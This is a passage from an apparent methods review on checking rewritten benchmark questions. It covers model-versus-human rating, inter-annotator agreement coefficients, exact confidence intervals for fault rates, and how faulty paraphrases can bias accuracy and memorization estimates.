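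### Whether a model can do the rating

If models could rate rewrites as well as people, researchers could check every rewrite instead of a sample. In 2024, Li and colleagues had both people and models score the same 80 pairs of questions. They took ten questions from each of four MMLU subjects and rewrote each one in two ways, with PertEval's paraphrasing and with PromptAttack, an adversarial method that alters a text to make language models fail. Eight people worked in four groups of two. Each group split the 80 pairs between its members, so every pair got four human scores. Three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, also scored the pairs. Averaged over the four groups and over the three models, the scores were as follows:

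| Subject | People: PromptAttack | People: PertEval | Models: PromptAttack | Models: PertEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 2.90 | 3.80 | 3.47 | 3.90 |
| World history | 2.38 | 4.05 | 3.40 | 4.07 |
| Professional psychology | 2.33 | 4.48 | 3.83 | 4.13 |
| Professional medicine | 2.80 | 4.38 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| All four | 2.60 | 4.18 | 3.73 | 4.07 |

People rated PertEval's rewrites about 1.6 points higher than the adversarial ones, but the models rated them only about 0.3 points higher. In professional medicine, the models rated both kinds the same, although every group of people rated PertEval's higher. People and models gave PertEval's rewrites similar scores but differed on the adversarial ones, which were more likely to be faulty and which a validator has to catch.

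The models may have been too lenient, or they may have understood damaged questions because they already knew the originals. The human annotators may also have been too harsh on clumsy wording that didn't change the knowledge required. Li and colleagues had no independent record of which rewrites were faulty, so we can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

The comparison is also small, with ten questions per subject, so changing one rewrite's score from 5 to 1 would shift that subject's average by 0.4. According to the acknowledgements, the volunteers who helped with the experiments included three from Alibaba Cloud, where part of the team worked. If these volunteers were among the raters, they may have recognized which rewrites were PertEval's. The three models are also long out of date.

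In college mathematics, all four groups rated PertEval's own paraphrases below the 4.0 borderline, with averages from 3.6 to 3.9. But GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on "mastered" mathematics questions hadn't changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased them, so their two checks disagree on whether the paraphrases preserved the required knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute the low ratings to short questions full of symbols, in which knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate.

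*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person each agree with the remaining people. Suppose two annotators and the model reject the boiling water rewrite, and a third annotator approves it. When the third annotator is left out, the item counts in the model's favour, because the model matches both remaining people and the third annotator matches neither.

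For each person, the test uses the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person (ρ_model) and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_person). Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if a significance test supports

ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. A model that beats at least half of the annotators passes. Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four styles of prompt on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

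This is encouraging, but faulty rewrites may be rare, which can defeat the basic version of the test. Suppose four of 100 rewrites are faulty. Three people each spot all four, and a model approves everything. Whichever person is left out, the model does worse than that person on four items and ties on the other 96, so ρ_person exceeds ρ_model by only 0.04. With an allowance of 0.1, the result is significant, and the model passes without catching any of the faults. Calderon and colleagues describe a modification for unbalanced labels, which anyone using the test on rewrites would need.

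*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that would reject this model. The method repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's, and measures how much the panel's chance-corrected agreement drops. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. The three people in the example never disagree, so the model may not add any disagreement.

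Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, though choosing the prompt afterwards somewhat inflates that figure. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of judgement is little reason to trust a model with another. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) used the earlier test to justify having Gemini 3 Flash grade answers to questions with false assumptions. That result doesn't show whether Gemini can detect that a rewrite has lost a condition.

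A team with preservation ratings could run the newer test. About 100 items are often enough, and the same people don't have to rate all of them, so a data set like PertEval's would be nearly large enough. But both tests treat the human ratings as correct. If the annotators don't know that pressure affects boiling and approve the faulty rewrite, a model that makes the same mistake will look like a good replacement for them.

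### What people miss when they inspect questions

People who know the subject can also approve a set of questions that is easier than the one it was meant to match. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to produce new versions of two reading comprehension benchmarks. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. The model wrote questions about the benchmarks' passages and made small edits to passages or questions, following guidelines like those the human writers had used.

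Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students then compared generated items with human-written ones, without knowing which were which. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP questions, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The human-written items did better on only two of the six kinds of item. Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally. Small departures from the guidelines in the human-written items stood out by comparison, though readers might not have noticed them in isolation.

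Seven models then answered both versions of the benchmarks. All of them scored higher on the generated version of DROP. Most also scored higher on the generated version of CondaQA, but Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on some measures, and the ranking of the models changed. Someone using CondaQA to choose a model could therefore choose a different one depending on the version they used.

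Poor quality control can't easily explain why the generated items made an easier test, since the items that were kept were individually sound. Before testing the models, Gill and colleagues kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid, and only questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer.

A model has more freedom when it writes a new question from a passage than when it rewrites an existing one, so rewrites may lose less difficulty. But the medical question with its misleading findings removed shows how rewriting could still make a question easier. If a rewriter tidied up every long question a little, the whole benchmark could become easier without any single rewrite looking faulty. The 16 researchers judged which items fitted the guidelines better, but nobody asked them which were harder. They might have noticed the difference if asked, but a small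 drop in difficulty across hundreds of questions is easier to measure by having separate groups of people answer the two versions.

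## What agreement between annotators shows

One annotator's verdict on a rewrite may come from a lapse of attention or an unusual idea of what counts as a hint. Researchers therefore often have several people judge the same rewrites independently and measure how often their verdicts match, which is called *inter-annotator agreement*. Annotators can agree because they all missed the same fault or all rejected the same bad rewrites, so high agreement is not evidence that the rewrites are good.

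### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of rewrites that got the same verdict from both annotators. It looks high whenever faults are rare. If two annotators each reject 5 of 100 rewrites at random, they will still agree on about 90, because both approve most of the rewrites.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement the two annotators would reach by chance if each kept their own rejection rate but chose which rewrites to reject at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the annotators who read nothing get a kappa of about 0.

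Cohen's kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts from two annotators. For three or more, researchers usually use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of annotators and calculates p_e, the agreement expected by chance, from their pooled verdicts. If a tenth of all verdicts are rejections, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Neither works well for 5-point ratings, because in their basic form both treat a 5 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 5 against a 1. *Krippendorff's alpha* can take the size of a disagreement into account:

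α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores that different people gave to the same rewrite. D_e is the average disagreement across all pairs of scores in the data, regardless of rewrite. Suppose one annotator gives four rewrites the scores 5, 5, 4 and 2, and another gives them 5, 4, 5 and 2. If every difference counts the same, alpha is 0.30. The version for ordered scales, which measures the distance between two values by how many scores lie between them, gives 0.56. Squaring the difference in points gives 0.85. All three are valid alphas for the same eight scores, so a paper has to specify which one it used. The ordered version is the natural choice for a scale like TrinEval's, where the steps are unequal.

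*Gwet's AC1* is an alternative for yes-or-no verdicts when one verdict is much more common than the other. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of rejections. When rejections are rare, this is small, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. That protects it from the sudden drops that kappa is known for, but it has a cost. The two annotators who rejected 5% of the rewrites without reading them get an AC1 of about 0.90.

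### How 91% agreement can give a kappa of 0.34

Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 240 rewrites, 80 of each of three kinds, as legal or illegal. The annotators agreed on 95.0% of the rewrites, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. For *Concept Reduction*, which strips away surface detail to expose a problem's structure, they agreed on 91.2%, but kappa was only 0.34.

The paper gives percentages and kappas, not counts. With illegal labels in the minority, only one table of whole numbers fits the two figures for Concept Reduction:

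| | Second annotator: legal | Second annotator: illegal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: legal | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| First annotator: illegal | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 78 | 2 | 80 |

The calculation is then:

p_o = (71 + 2) / 80 = 0.9125

p_e = (71/80 × 78/80) + (9/80 × 2/80) ≈ 0.868

κ = (0.9125 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.34

Chance alone would have produced nearly 87% agreement, so the annotators could exceed chance by at most about 13 points. Their seven disagreements reduced that margin by almost 9 points.

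Raw agreement mostly reflects the 71 rewrites that both people approved. To see how well they agreed on the faults, divide twice the number of rewrites they both rejected by the total number of rejections:

agreement on faults = (2 × 2) / (9 + 2) ≈ 36%

For about 36% of the 11 rejections, the other annotator also rejected the same rewrite. This figure matters far more than the 91% to anyone who wants to use the verdicts to remove faulty rewrites.

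Zhang and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of illegal labels, which raises chance agreement. That is correct but incomplete, because rare faults lower kappa only by increasing the effect of each disagreement. The figures for the other two kinds of rewrite show this. *Decomposition* spells out a problem's subgoals, and *Typed Reformulation* recasts it as a different kind of task, for example by turning a command into a question. The counts below are again the ones that fit the published figures.

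| | Concept Reduction | Decomposition | Typed Reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both said legal | 71 | 79 | 60 |
| Only one said illegal | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Both said illegal | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Raw agreement | 91.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on faults | 36% | 100% | 86% |

Faults were rarest in Decomposition, where kappa is 1.00. But that figure depends on a single rewrite, the only one the annotators rejected. If one annotator had approved it, raw agreement would have fallen only to 98.8%, while kappa would have fallen to 0.

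AC1 has the opposite weakness. It makes Concept Reduction and Typed Reformulation look almost the same, although the annotators agreed on most of the faults in one and few in the other. The two annotators who read nothing would also get the AC1 of 0.90 found for Concept Reduction. Either coefficient can mislead on its own, and reporting the counts takes up no more space.

The two annotators who checked Concept Reduction disagreed less than a kappa of 0.34 suggests. Both of the second annotator's rejections were among the first annotator's nine, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. With nine rejections from one person and two from the other, 0.34 is the highest possible kappa. They seem to have looked for the same faults, and either the first annotator was stricter or the second was less attentive. The share of faulty rewrites in this group is 11% by the first annotator's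 count and 2.5% by the second's. Someone could reread the seven disputed rewrites in half an hour to judge which figure is closer to the truth, which no agreement coefficient can show.

The table also shows how many rewrites both annotators rejected, which an agreement figure does not. All 240 rewrites had already passed the paper's validation, which included a rule-based screen and a review by GPT-4o. But both annotators rejected 18 of them, including 15 of the 80 Typed Reformulations, almost one in five. Kappa is high for that group because the annotators agreed on so many rejections.

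### Agreement among people and agreement with a pipeline

In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, three undergraduates scored 480 rewritten problems from P2NPCBench, the paper's programming benchmark, without discussing them. They rejected a smaller share of the rewrites than Zhang and colleagues' annotators did, and agreed more on which ones to reject. A score of 0 meant the rewrite was unfaithful, while a 1 or 2 recorded how far a faithful rewrite had moved from the original wording. Fleiss' kappa was 0.79 for the full scale and 0.85 for faithfulness alone (0 against 1 or 2), so most of the disagreement was about style.

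The paper also gives this kappa separately for the benchmark's two classes of problem, 0.84 and 0.87. These figures and the number of rewrites that failed by majority vote, 12 and 8, nearly determine the individual verdicts. The annotators must have split over eight or nine rewrites in all. When one annotator gave a rewrite a 0, another annotator did too about 86% of the time, compared with 36% for Concept Reduction.

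The instructions probably helped annotators agree, because people can check the listed reasons for a 0 one by one. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether a rewrite that deliberately removes detail had removed something that mattered, and two careful people could easily disagree about that.

The researchers removed the 20 rewrites that a majority had scored 0. By the same reconstruction, another two or six got a 0 from only one annotator and stayed in the benchmark. The instructions told annotators to give a 0 when in doubt, so some of these rewrites may be sound. But the one annotator who gave a 0 may have been the only one to notice a changed limit.

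Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, report even higher agreement, but of a different kind. They study how often models answer a question correctly across many wordings, so they need paraphrases that don't change the question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, which then had to pass checks by two other models and a smaller program that tests whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of 1,072 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Agreement was 96.9% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 97.7% for GSM8K and 98.0% for TruthfulQA.

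Each pair went to only one annotator, so these percentages measure agreement between a person and the pipeline, not agreement among people, as Faghih and colleagues point out themselves. The annotators checked paraphrases that the pipeline had already kept, so the percentages are just the share of paraphrases that one person approved. An annotator who approved every paraphrase would have scored 100%. Cohen's kappa would be 0 however careful the annotators were, because when one of the two verdicts is always yes, the raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

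An approval rate still gives a rough estimate of how many faulty paraphrases got through, since single readers objected to about 28 of the 1,072. But nobody knows whether a second reader would have objected to the same 28, a different 28, or 100. *Same Question, Different Answers*, an earlier study by the same team, reports 92% to 98% agreement for about 1,250 pairs, in wording that a hurried reader could mistake for agreement among the annotators.

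### TrinEval reports no agreement figure

Xu and colleagues had three people rate each of their 112 sampled rewrites, so they could have calculated any of these coefficients, but they report none. According to the paper, "consensus-building discussions" before the annotation ensured reliability, and averaging the scores reduced the effect of individual bias.

Without an agreement coefficient or the individual scores, a reader can't tell how often one annotator gave a rewrite a 2 for a major fault while the other two gave it a 5. The paper's averages could come from almost no such disagreements or from dozens.

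An alpha that accounts for the order of the scores would help, but it wouldn't be enough for this scale, because it usually counts a 5 against a 3 as a bigger disagreement than a 3 against a 2. On TrinEval's scale, annotators who give a 5 and a 3 both think the question is solvable and differ over how easy it is to read, while those who give a 3 and a 2 may disagree about whether the rewrite works at all. Xu and colleagues could also have counted scores of 3 or more as passes and reported how often the three annotators agreed on the failures.

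Discussing the task beforehand is good practice when it clarifies the instructions. If one annotator thinks "redundant content" includes harmless filler words and another doesn't, their scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the rewrites. A short discussion can fix that. Ideally, the annotators discuss practice items from outside the sample. Xu and colleagues don't specify which questions the annotators discussed or what they decided.

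Discussion can also spread a mistake. For example, one annotator might argue that a practice item like the boiling water question can omit the pressure, because anyone who knows physics will assume normal conditions. If the other two accept this, all three will approve every rewrite with a similar omission. Their errors are then no longer independent, even though they still fill in their forms separately, as TrinEval's annotators did.

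How much a second and third annotator add depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each of the three overlooks 20% of missing conditions. If they do so independently, all three overlook the same condition 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and a majority does about 10% of the time. If they overlook exactly the same conditions, all three miss 20%, so the extra two annotators add nothing even though all three agree perfectly. Averaging has the same limit, because it cancels errors in opposite directions but keeps those that everyone makes.

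The order of work matters more than whether annotators talk to each other. They can agree on the rules, judge the rewrites alone, and hand in their verdicts, which the researchers use to calculate an agreement coefficient. The annotators then discuss the rewrites they disagreed about and settle on final verdicts. The coefficient therefore measures agreement between independent judgements, and the benchmark still benefits from the discussion.

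### Reliable verdicts can still be wrong

A verdict is *reliable* if other annotators, or the same ones on another day, would give it too. It is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is whether the rewrite requires the same knowledge as the original. Agreement coefficients measure reliability. Annotators can be consistent and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high, so high agreement doesn't show that their verdicts are valid.

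Annotators with similar backgrounds can make the same mistake. Suppose three Americans check the question about the legal age for buying alcohol, and the rewrite has dropped "in the United States". They may all approve it because they assume the question is about their own country. If a British annotator joins and objects, agreement falls, but the verdicts become more informative. A research team that selects or trains annotators to maximize kappa could end up excluding the person who notices the omission.

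Instructions can also lead annotators to miss the same faults. P2NPCBench's annotators had to compare each rewrite with its original without solving the problem. Some of the rewrites give a limit that the reader has to work out, and others add constraints that aren't supposed to change the answer. A person who isn't solving the problem may not notice that such a limit is off by one, or that an added constraint rules out a solution. Three people following the same instruction would then all miss the fault, and kappa would go up.

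The three annotators were also close in skill, all with ratings between 1200 and 1399 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. But the researchers had checked each rewrite by other means before any person saw it. A program ran a trusted solution on the rewrite's examples and tested added formal constraints against the original inputs, and a separate model had to solve the rewritten problem. These checks have weaknesses too, but different ones from those of a person who reads a problem without solving it.

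Researchers can test the validity of annotators' verdicts directly by planting faults. They could take 30 sound rewrites, remove a necessary condition from ten, add a hint to another ten, and mix all 30 in with the rest. If annotators reject 18 of the 20 damaged rewrites and approve nine of the ten sound ones, their other verdicts deserve some trust. If they catch all the missing conditions and none of the hints, their ratings are not evidence of whether a rewrite contains a hint, however well the annotators agree. The planted faults have to be about as subtle as real ones, because annotators can catch obvious faults without reading carefully.

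### Disagreement on items, agreement on the ranking

Moderate agreement isn't always a problem. In 2021, Hosking and Lapata compared four systems that paraphrase questions, including their own, Separator. For each of 200 questions, they paired the systems' paraphrases in every possible way, and three crowd workers chose the paraphrase in each pair that better preserved the original meaning. This produced 3,600 choices, with each system involved in 1,800.

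Two teams later repeated this part of the study independently, with new participants and the same paraphrases. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.539, which is moderate by common rules of thumb. If annotators choose between two options about equally often, this kappa corresponds to roughly 77% raw agreement, compared with 50% by chance. Steen and Markert (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, measured 81.3% raw agreement and did not correct for chance. In both studies, annotators gave different answers on a fair number of items.

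The ranking of the systems hardly changed. The scores below are each system's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

| System | Hosking and Lapata | Arvan and Parde | Steen and Markert |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | 1 | −3 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −13 | −9 |
| DiPS | −39 | −45 | −46 |

The four systems rank in the same order in all three studies. There are only 24 possible orders, but the scores are also close, which makes the result more remarkable.

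A ranking can be stable even when annotators disagree, because errors on individual items largely cancel out over many items. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each annotator picks the better system's paraphrase only 60% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 52% of the items (0.6² + 0.4²), for a kappa of about 0.04, which is barely above chance. But over 600 choices, the better system would win 360 on average. If the systems were equally good, each would average 300 wins, with a standard deviation of about 12, so 60 extra wins are far too many to be luck.

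This works only if the errors don't favour one system and the systems are far enough apart. Separator and Latent BoW are close, and Arvan and Parde's reproduction found a statistically significant difference between the two systems, while Steen and Markert's didn't.

Steen and Markert also warn against reading too much into the success of the reproductions, because many of the choices were very easy. VAE returned the original question unchanged in 46% of cases, and DiPS often produced a placeholder where a word should have been. Steen and Markert simulated an annotator who prefers an exact copy of the question, otherwise avoids placeholders, and otherwise chooses at random. These rules require no understanding of the questions, yet they reproduced the human ranking with VAE first and DiPS last, except that the two systems in the middle were reversed. Current models rarely make such crude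 mistakes, so agreement is likely to be lower when people compare their rewrites.

VAE came first in a ranking of how well paraphrases preserve meaning, which an exact copy of the question would do perfectly. But a copy is useless for testing whether a model has memorized the original. Hosking and Lapata also asked which paraphrase differed more in wording, and VAE's differed the least. A paraphrase can win a head-to-head comparison without being acceptable, since one version of the boiling water question would still win if both had left out the pressure.

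### What the verdicts are for

How much agreement is enough depends on what researchers want to do with the verdicts.

Benchmark builders who want to throw out individual bad rewrites need annotators who agree on the faults. Raw agreement and a good average rating are almost no help with this. If agreement on faults is as low as the 36% for Concept Reduction, a majority vote or a rule that both annotators must object will leave many disputed rewrites in the benchmark. It would be safer to remove or reexamine any rewrite that at least one annotator rejects. For Concept Reduction, that means nine of the 80 rewrites, instead of the two that both annotators rejected. The other seven may include some sound rewrites, but a model can write replacements at almost no cost.

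Moderate agreement on single items is enough to compare two rewriters, provided that there are many items and the annotators don't know which rewriter produced which version. The comparison is more convincing if each annotator's ratings, taken separately, put the rewriters in the same order. Xu and colleagues' average ratings are higher for GPT-4o than for Qwen. If all three annotators rated GPT-4o's rewrites higher, which would be easy to report, a low alpha would matter much less. The comparison could still be distorted if all the annotators missed the same flaw, such as hints, and one rewriter introduced it more often.

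Certifying that a benchmark's rewrites are sound is the most demanding use, because it depends on how many rewrites are faulty. Two annotators can rank every rewrite in the same order and still draw the line between acceptable and faulty in different places. In one set of 80 rewrites, this led to a fault rate of 2.5% from one annotator and 11% from the other. Averaging the two would give about 7%, which matches neither annotator's judgment. Researchers who want to certify a benchmark need annotators who agree on where the line is, and evidence that it is in the right place, such as results from testing the annotators on planted faults. They also need to have checked enough rewrites for the estimated fault rate to be reliable.

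## From a checked sample to a claim about the whole benchmark

If TrinEval's percentages are based on the smallest numbers of questions that fit them, people got the original right but the rewrite wrong for one of 27 questions with Qwen and one of 30 with GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues use these results to support a conclusion about all 4,343 rewrites by Qwen and 4,645 by GPT-4o.

### What one failure in 27 leaves open

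One failure in 27 suggests a fault rate of 3.7%, but a sample that small could easily contain one failure if the true rate were 1% or 10%. An *exact 95% interval* gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its upper limit is the rate p at which a sample of 27 would contain no failures or one failure only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁷ + 27p(1 − p)²⁶ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 19.0%

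The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. The lower limit is the rate at which at least one failure would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)²⁷ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.09%

Larger samples with about the same failure rate give much narrower intervals:

| Failures | Items checked | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3.7% | 0.09% to 19.0% |
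| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 0.08% to 17.2% |
| 10 | 300 | 3.3% | 1.6% to 6.0% |
| 33 | 1,000 | 3.3% | 2.3% to 4.6% |

The range in the first row corresponds to between 4 and about 820 faulty rewrites in Qwen's full set. Qwen's percentage also fits two failures in 54 questions, in which case the upper limit is still about 13%. Even with no failures in 27 questions, the upper limit would be 12.8%.

The textbook approximation, which treats the error as normally distributed, gives an interval of −3.4% to 10.8% for one failure in 27. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper limit is far too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this approximation for small evaluations and recommends exact or Bayesian methods.

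Three people answered each item, so it is tempting to count 81 answers for Qwen instead of 27 items. Three failures in 81 is the same 3.7%, but the upper limit drops to 10.4%. That precision is false. If the boiling water rewrite lacks the pressure, three annotators who know the physics will probably all fail it, and the second and third failures say nothing about any other rewrite. A standard adjustment divides the number of answers by

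1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of annotators per item and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same item. With three annotators and ρ = 1, the 81 answers are worth 27 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 40. Extra annotators make each verdict more dependable, but it takes extra items to find out how common faults are.

The same three people rate every item, so their habits also affect every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that statistical tests give higher p-values when they account for how each rater behaves across items, so tests that leave this out make results look more certain than they are.

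All of these intervals assume a random sample, but Xu and colleagues took one question from every subject, which gives every subject the same weight. Professional law makes up about 11% of MMLU's test set but less than 2% of the sample. Many of its questions are long case descriptions, and Qwen is known to drop background information from long questions, so a sample in proportion to the benchmark might have revealed more faults. The results with the smallest denominators also cover only the roughly half of the items that the annotators could answer, presumably the easier ones.

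### Rewrites outside the sample

The annotators saw only rewrites that had passed TrinEval's filter, which discarded about two thirds of MMLU with these two rewriters. Their check therefore applies only to questions that passed. A question is more likely to pass if its answer follows from the text without the options, so these questions are probably more self-contained than MMLU as a whole.

The check doesn't cover every model that rewrote questions for the paper either. Xu and colleagues used rewrites by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for their newer results, including all the rewrites of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and they report no human check of these models' rewrites.

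Fault rates can differ widely between rewriters. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, had three models paraphrase questions that a program had generated from templates. Its creators inspected 50 paraphrases from each model and judged 96% of those from GPT-OSS 20B equivalent to the template, 78% from Qwen3 4B and 62% from Gemma 3 27B. With 50 items, the 95% intervals for the fault rate are about 0.5% to 14% for the best rewriter and 25% to 53% for the worst. All three wrote fluently at least 94% of the time, so fluency did not show which model best preserved the meaning of the questions.

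Deleting the unfaithful rewrites found in a sample doesn't remove those in the rest of the benchmark. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* deleted the 20 unfaithful rewrites that annotators found among 480 (4.2%). The benchmark has 2,114 rewritten problems, so more than 1,600 had no human check. At the same rate, about 70 of those would be unfaithful, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 105.

Even that range is too narrow. A model produced many of the problems by rewriting earlier rewrites, and the 2,114 problems belong to 295 chains of rewrites. An error early in a chain can carry over to every later problem in it, so 480 of these problems provide less information than 480 unrelated ones.

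### How faulty rewrites distort a score

Suppose a model would answer a share a of sound rewrites correctly. If a share d of the rewrites is unanswerable, and the model gets a share c of those right by guessing, its accuracy becomes:

accuracy = (1 − d)a + dc

With a = 80%, d = 10% and c = 25%, this is 72% + 2.5% = 74.5%. The score has fallen by 5.5 points without any memorization. A fault rate of 10% is realistic. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), three annotators judged rewrites of questions into other formats and found that 91.67% kept the intended answer and 90.67% were self-contained.

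The value of c can differ from the rate for blind guessing. If every fault leads a knowledgeable model to a wrong answer, as the missing pressure does in the boiling water question, c is 0 and the score falls to 72%. A model that has memorized the originals may still get 80% of the damaged questions right, in which case its score doesn't fall. Someone who treats a fall in accuracy as evidence of memorization would then suspect the wrong model.

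Added hints work the other way. If a share h of the rewrites contains a hint, and the model gets a share g of those right, then:

accuracy = (1 − h)a + hg

With a = 80%, h = 10% and g = 95%, the score rises to 81.5%. A weak model can gain more because it has more room to improve. With a = 40%, g = 90% and the same h, the score rises by five points. Lost information lowers the weak model's score by only 1.5 points if it guesses at 25%, because it would have failed most of those questions anyway. A mixture of both faults therefore tends to narrow the gap between strong and weak models' scores.

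Hints can also hide memorization. Suppose a model scores 80% on the originals but would score 70% on sound rewrites. If a fifth of the rewrites contain hints that raise its accuracy on them to 95%, it scores 75% overall, and the gap shrinks from ten points to five.

When Majurski and Matuszek had models rewrite questions with background information, accuracy rose by 13 points on average across models and question sets. Accuracy was also about 13 points higher on the rewrites than on the original questions with the same kind of background attached, so some of the gain probably comes from clearer wording or added hints.

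### Thirty-four models on paraphrased questions

No human checked the paraphrases in the largest study of this kind discussed here. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from MMLU and five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The model refused to paraphrase only 31 of the questions. The study did not filter the paraphrases, so it avoids TrinEval's selection problem but keeps every faulty paraphrase.

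The 34 models averaged about 58.7% accuracy on the originals and 54% on the paraphrases. Their ranking hardly changed. *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order, apart from ties. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that models struggle with linguistic variation and that benchmarks may overstate the models' abilities.

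Faulty paraphrases could produce the same pattern. Solving the formula for d, with guessing at 25%, gives:

d = (58.7 − 54) / (58.7 − 25) ≈ 14%

If 14% of the paraphrases were unanswerable, that would account for the whole fall. The models' ranking would not change, because the formula applies the same linear function to every score. A model at 87% would drop to about 78%, and one at 40% to about 38%.

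The prompt gives some reason to expect faults. It told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning but avoid negations, and MMLU has many questions like the one about what an activation record does *not* contain. The paraphrase has to find a substitute such as "absent from" or it reverses the question. The prompt also told the model to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". Many HellaSwag passages break off mid-sentence, and the options supply the rest, so completing the sentence can spoil the question. (Xiao and Cheng's clean models lost about 21 points on paraphrased HellaSwag items.)

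Lunardi and colleagues used the models' answers to validate the paraphrases. They added paraphrases of a question one at a time and counted how many different answers a model gave. The count rose steadily, and they argue that an erratic pattern might have indicated changes in meaning. But the count can never fall, because the answer to each added paraphrase is either a repeat or new. Faulty paraphrases would make it rise faster. They also found the same average accuracy, 54%, on the first and fifth paraphrases, as one would expect if both contained the same share of faults. They list manual checks as future work.

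Their consistency figures offer a rough test of the 14% fault rate. An otherwise perfectly consistent model would change its answer at least once on about 43% of the questions if the faults fell at random across paraphrases, and on about 14% if they always hit the same questions. On average, the models changed their answers on 15% to 30%. Real models also change their answers on some sound paraphrases, so faults scattered at random at a 14% rate would produce more changes than this. Faults concentrated in certain questions could still explain much of the fall.

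*Same Question, Different Answers* criticizes earlier paraphrase studies for this lack of validation, and its own human check makes the problem easier to measure. Its questions have no options to guess from, so c is close to 0 and the expected fall is roughly d × a. For GPT-4.1 it compares with the actual fall as follows:

| Benchmark | Paraphrases people rejected | Expected fall if GPT-4.1 failed them all | Actual fall |
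|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 7.1 points | 4.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 5.4% | 5.1 points | 3.9 points |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |

On three of the four benchmarks, the rejected paraphrases could explain the whole fall. GPT-4.1 probably answered some of them correctly, so this is an upper estimate.

When a stricter filter required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase as well, the share that people accepted rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The researchers also measured how often a model's majority result over all wordings differed from its result on the original. With the stricter filter, this fell from 3.1% to 2.0% of questions for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. Bad paraphrases probably caused some of the strong models' apparent sensitivity to wording, while GPT-3.5's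 sensitivity was mostly real.

### What TrinEval's headline rests on

Xu and colleagues' best-known result is that models have memorized about a fifth of MMLU's "knowledge points". For each question, they compare a capability score with a memorization score. The capability score is the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. The memorization score is the average log-probability of the 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probability. If even these tokens get a high probability, the text was probably in the model's training data.

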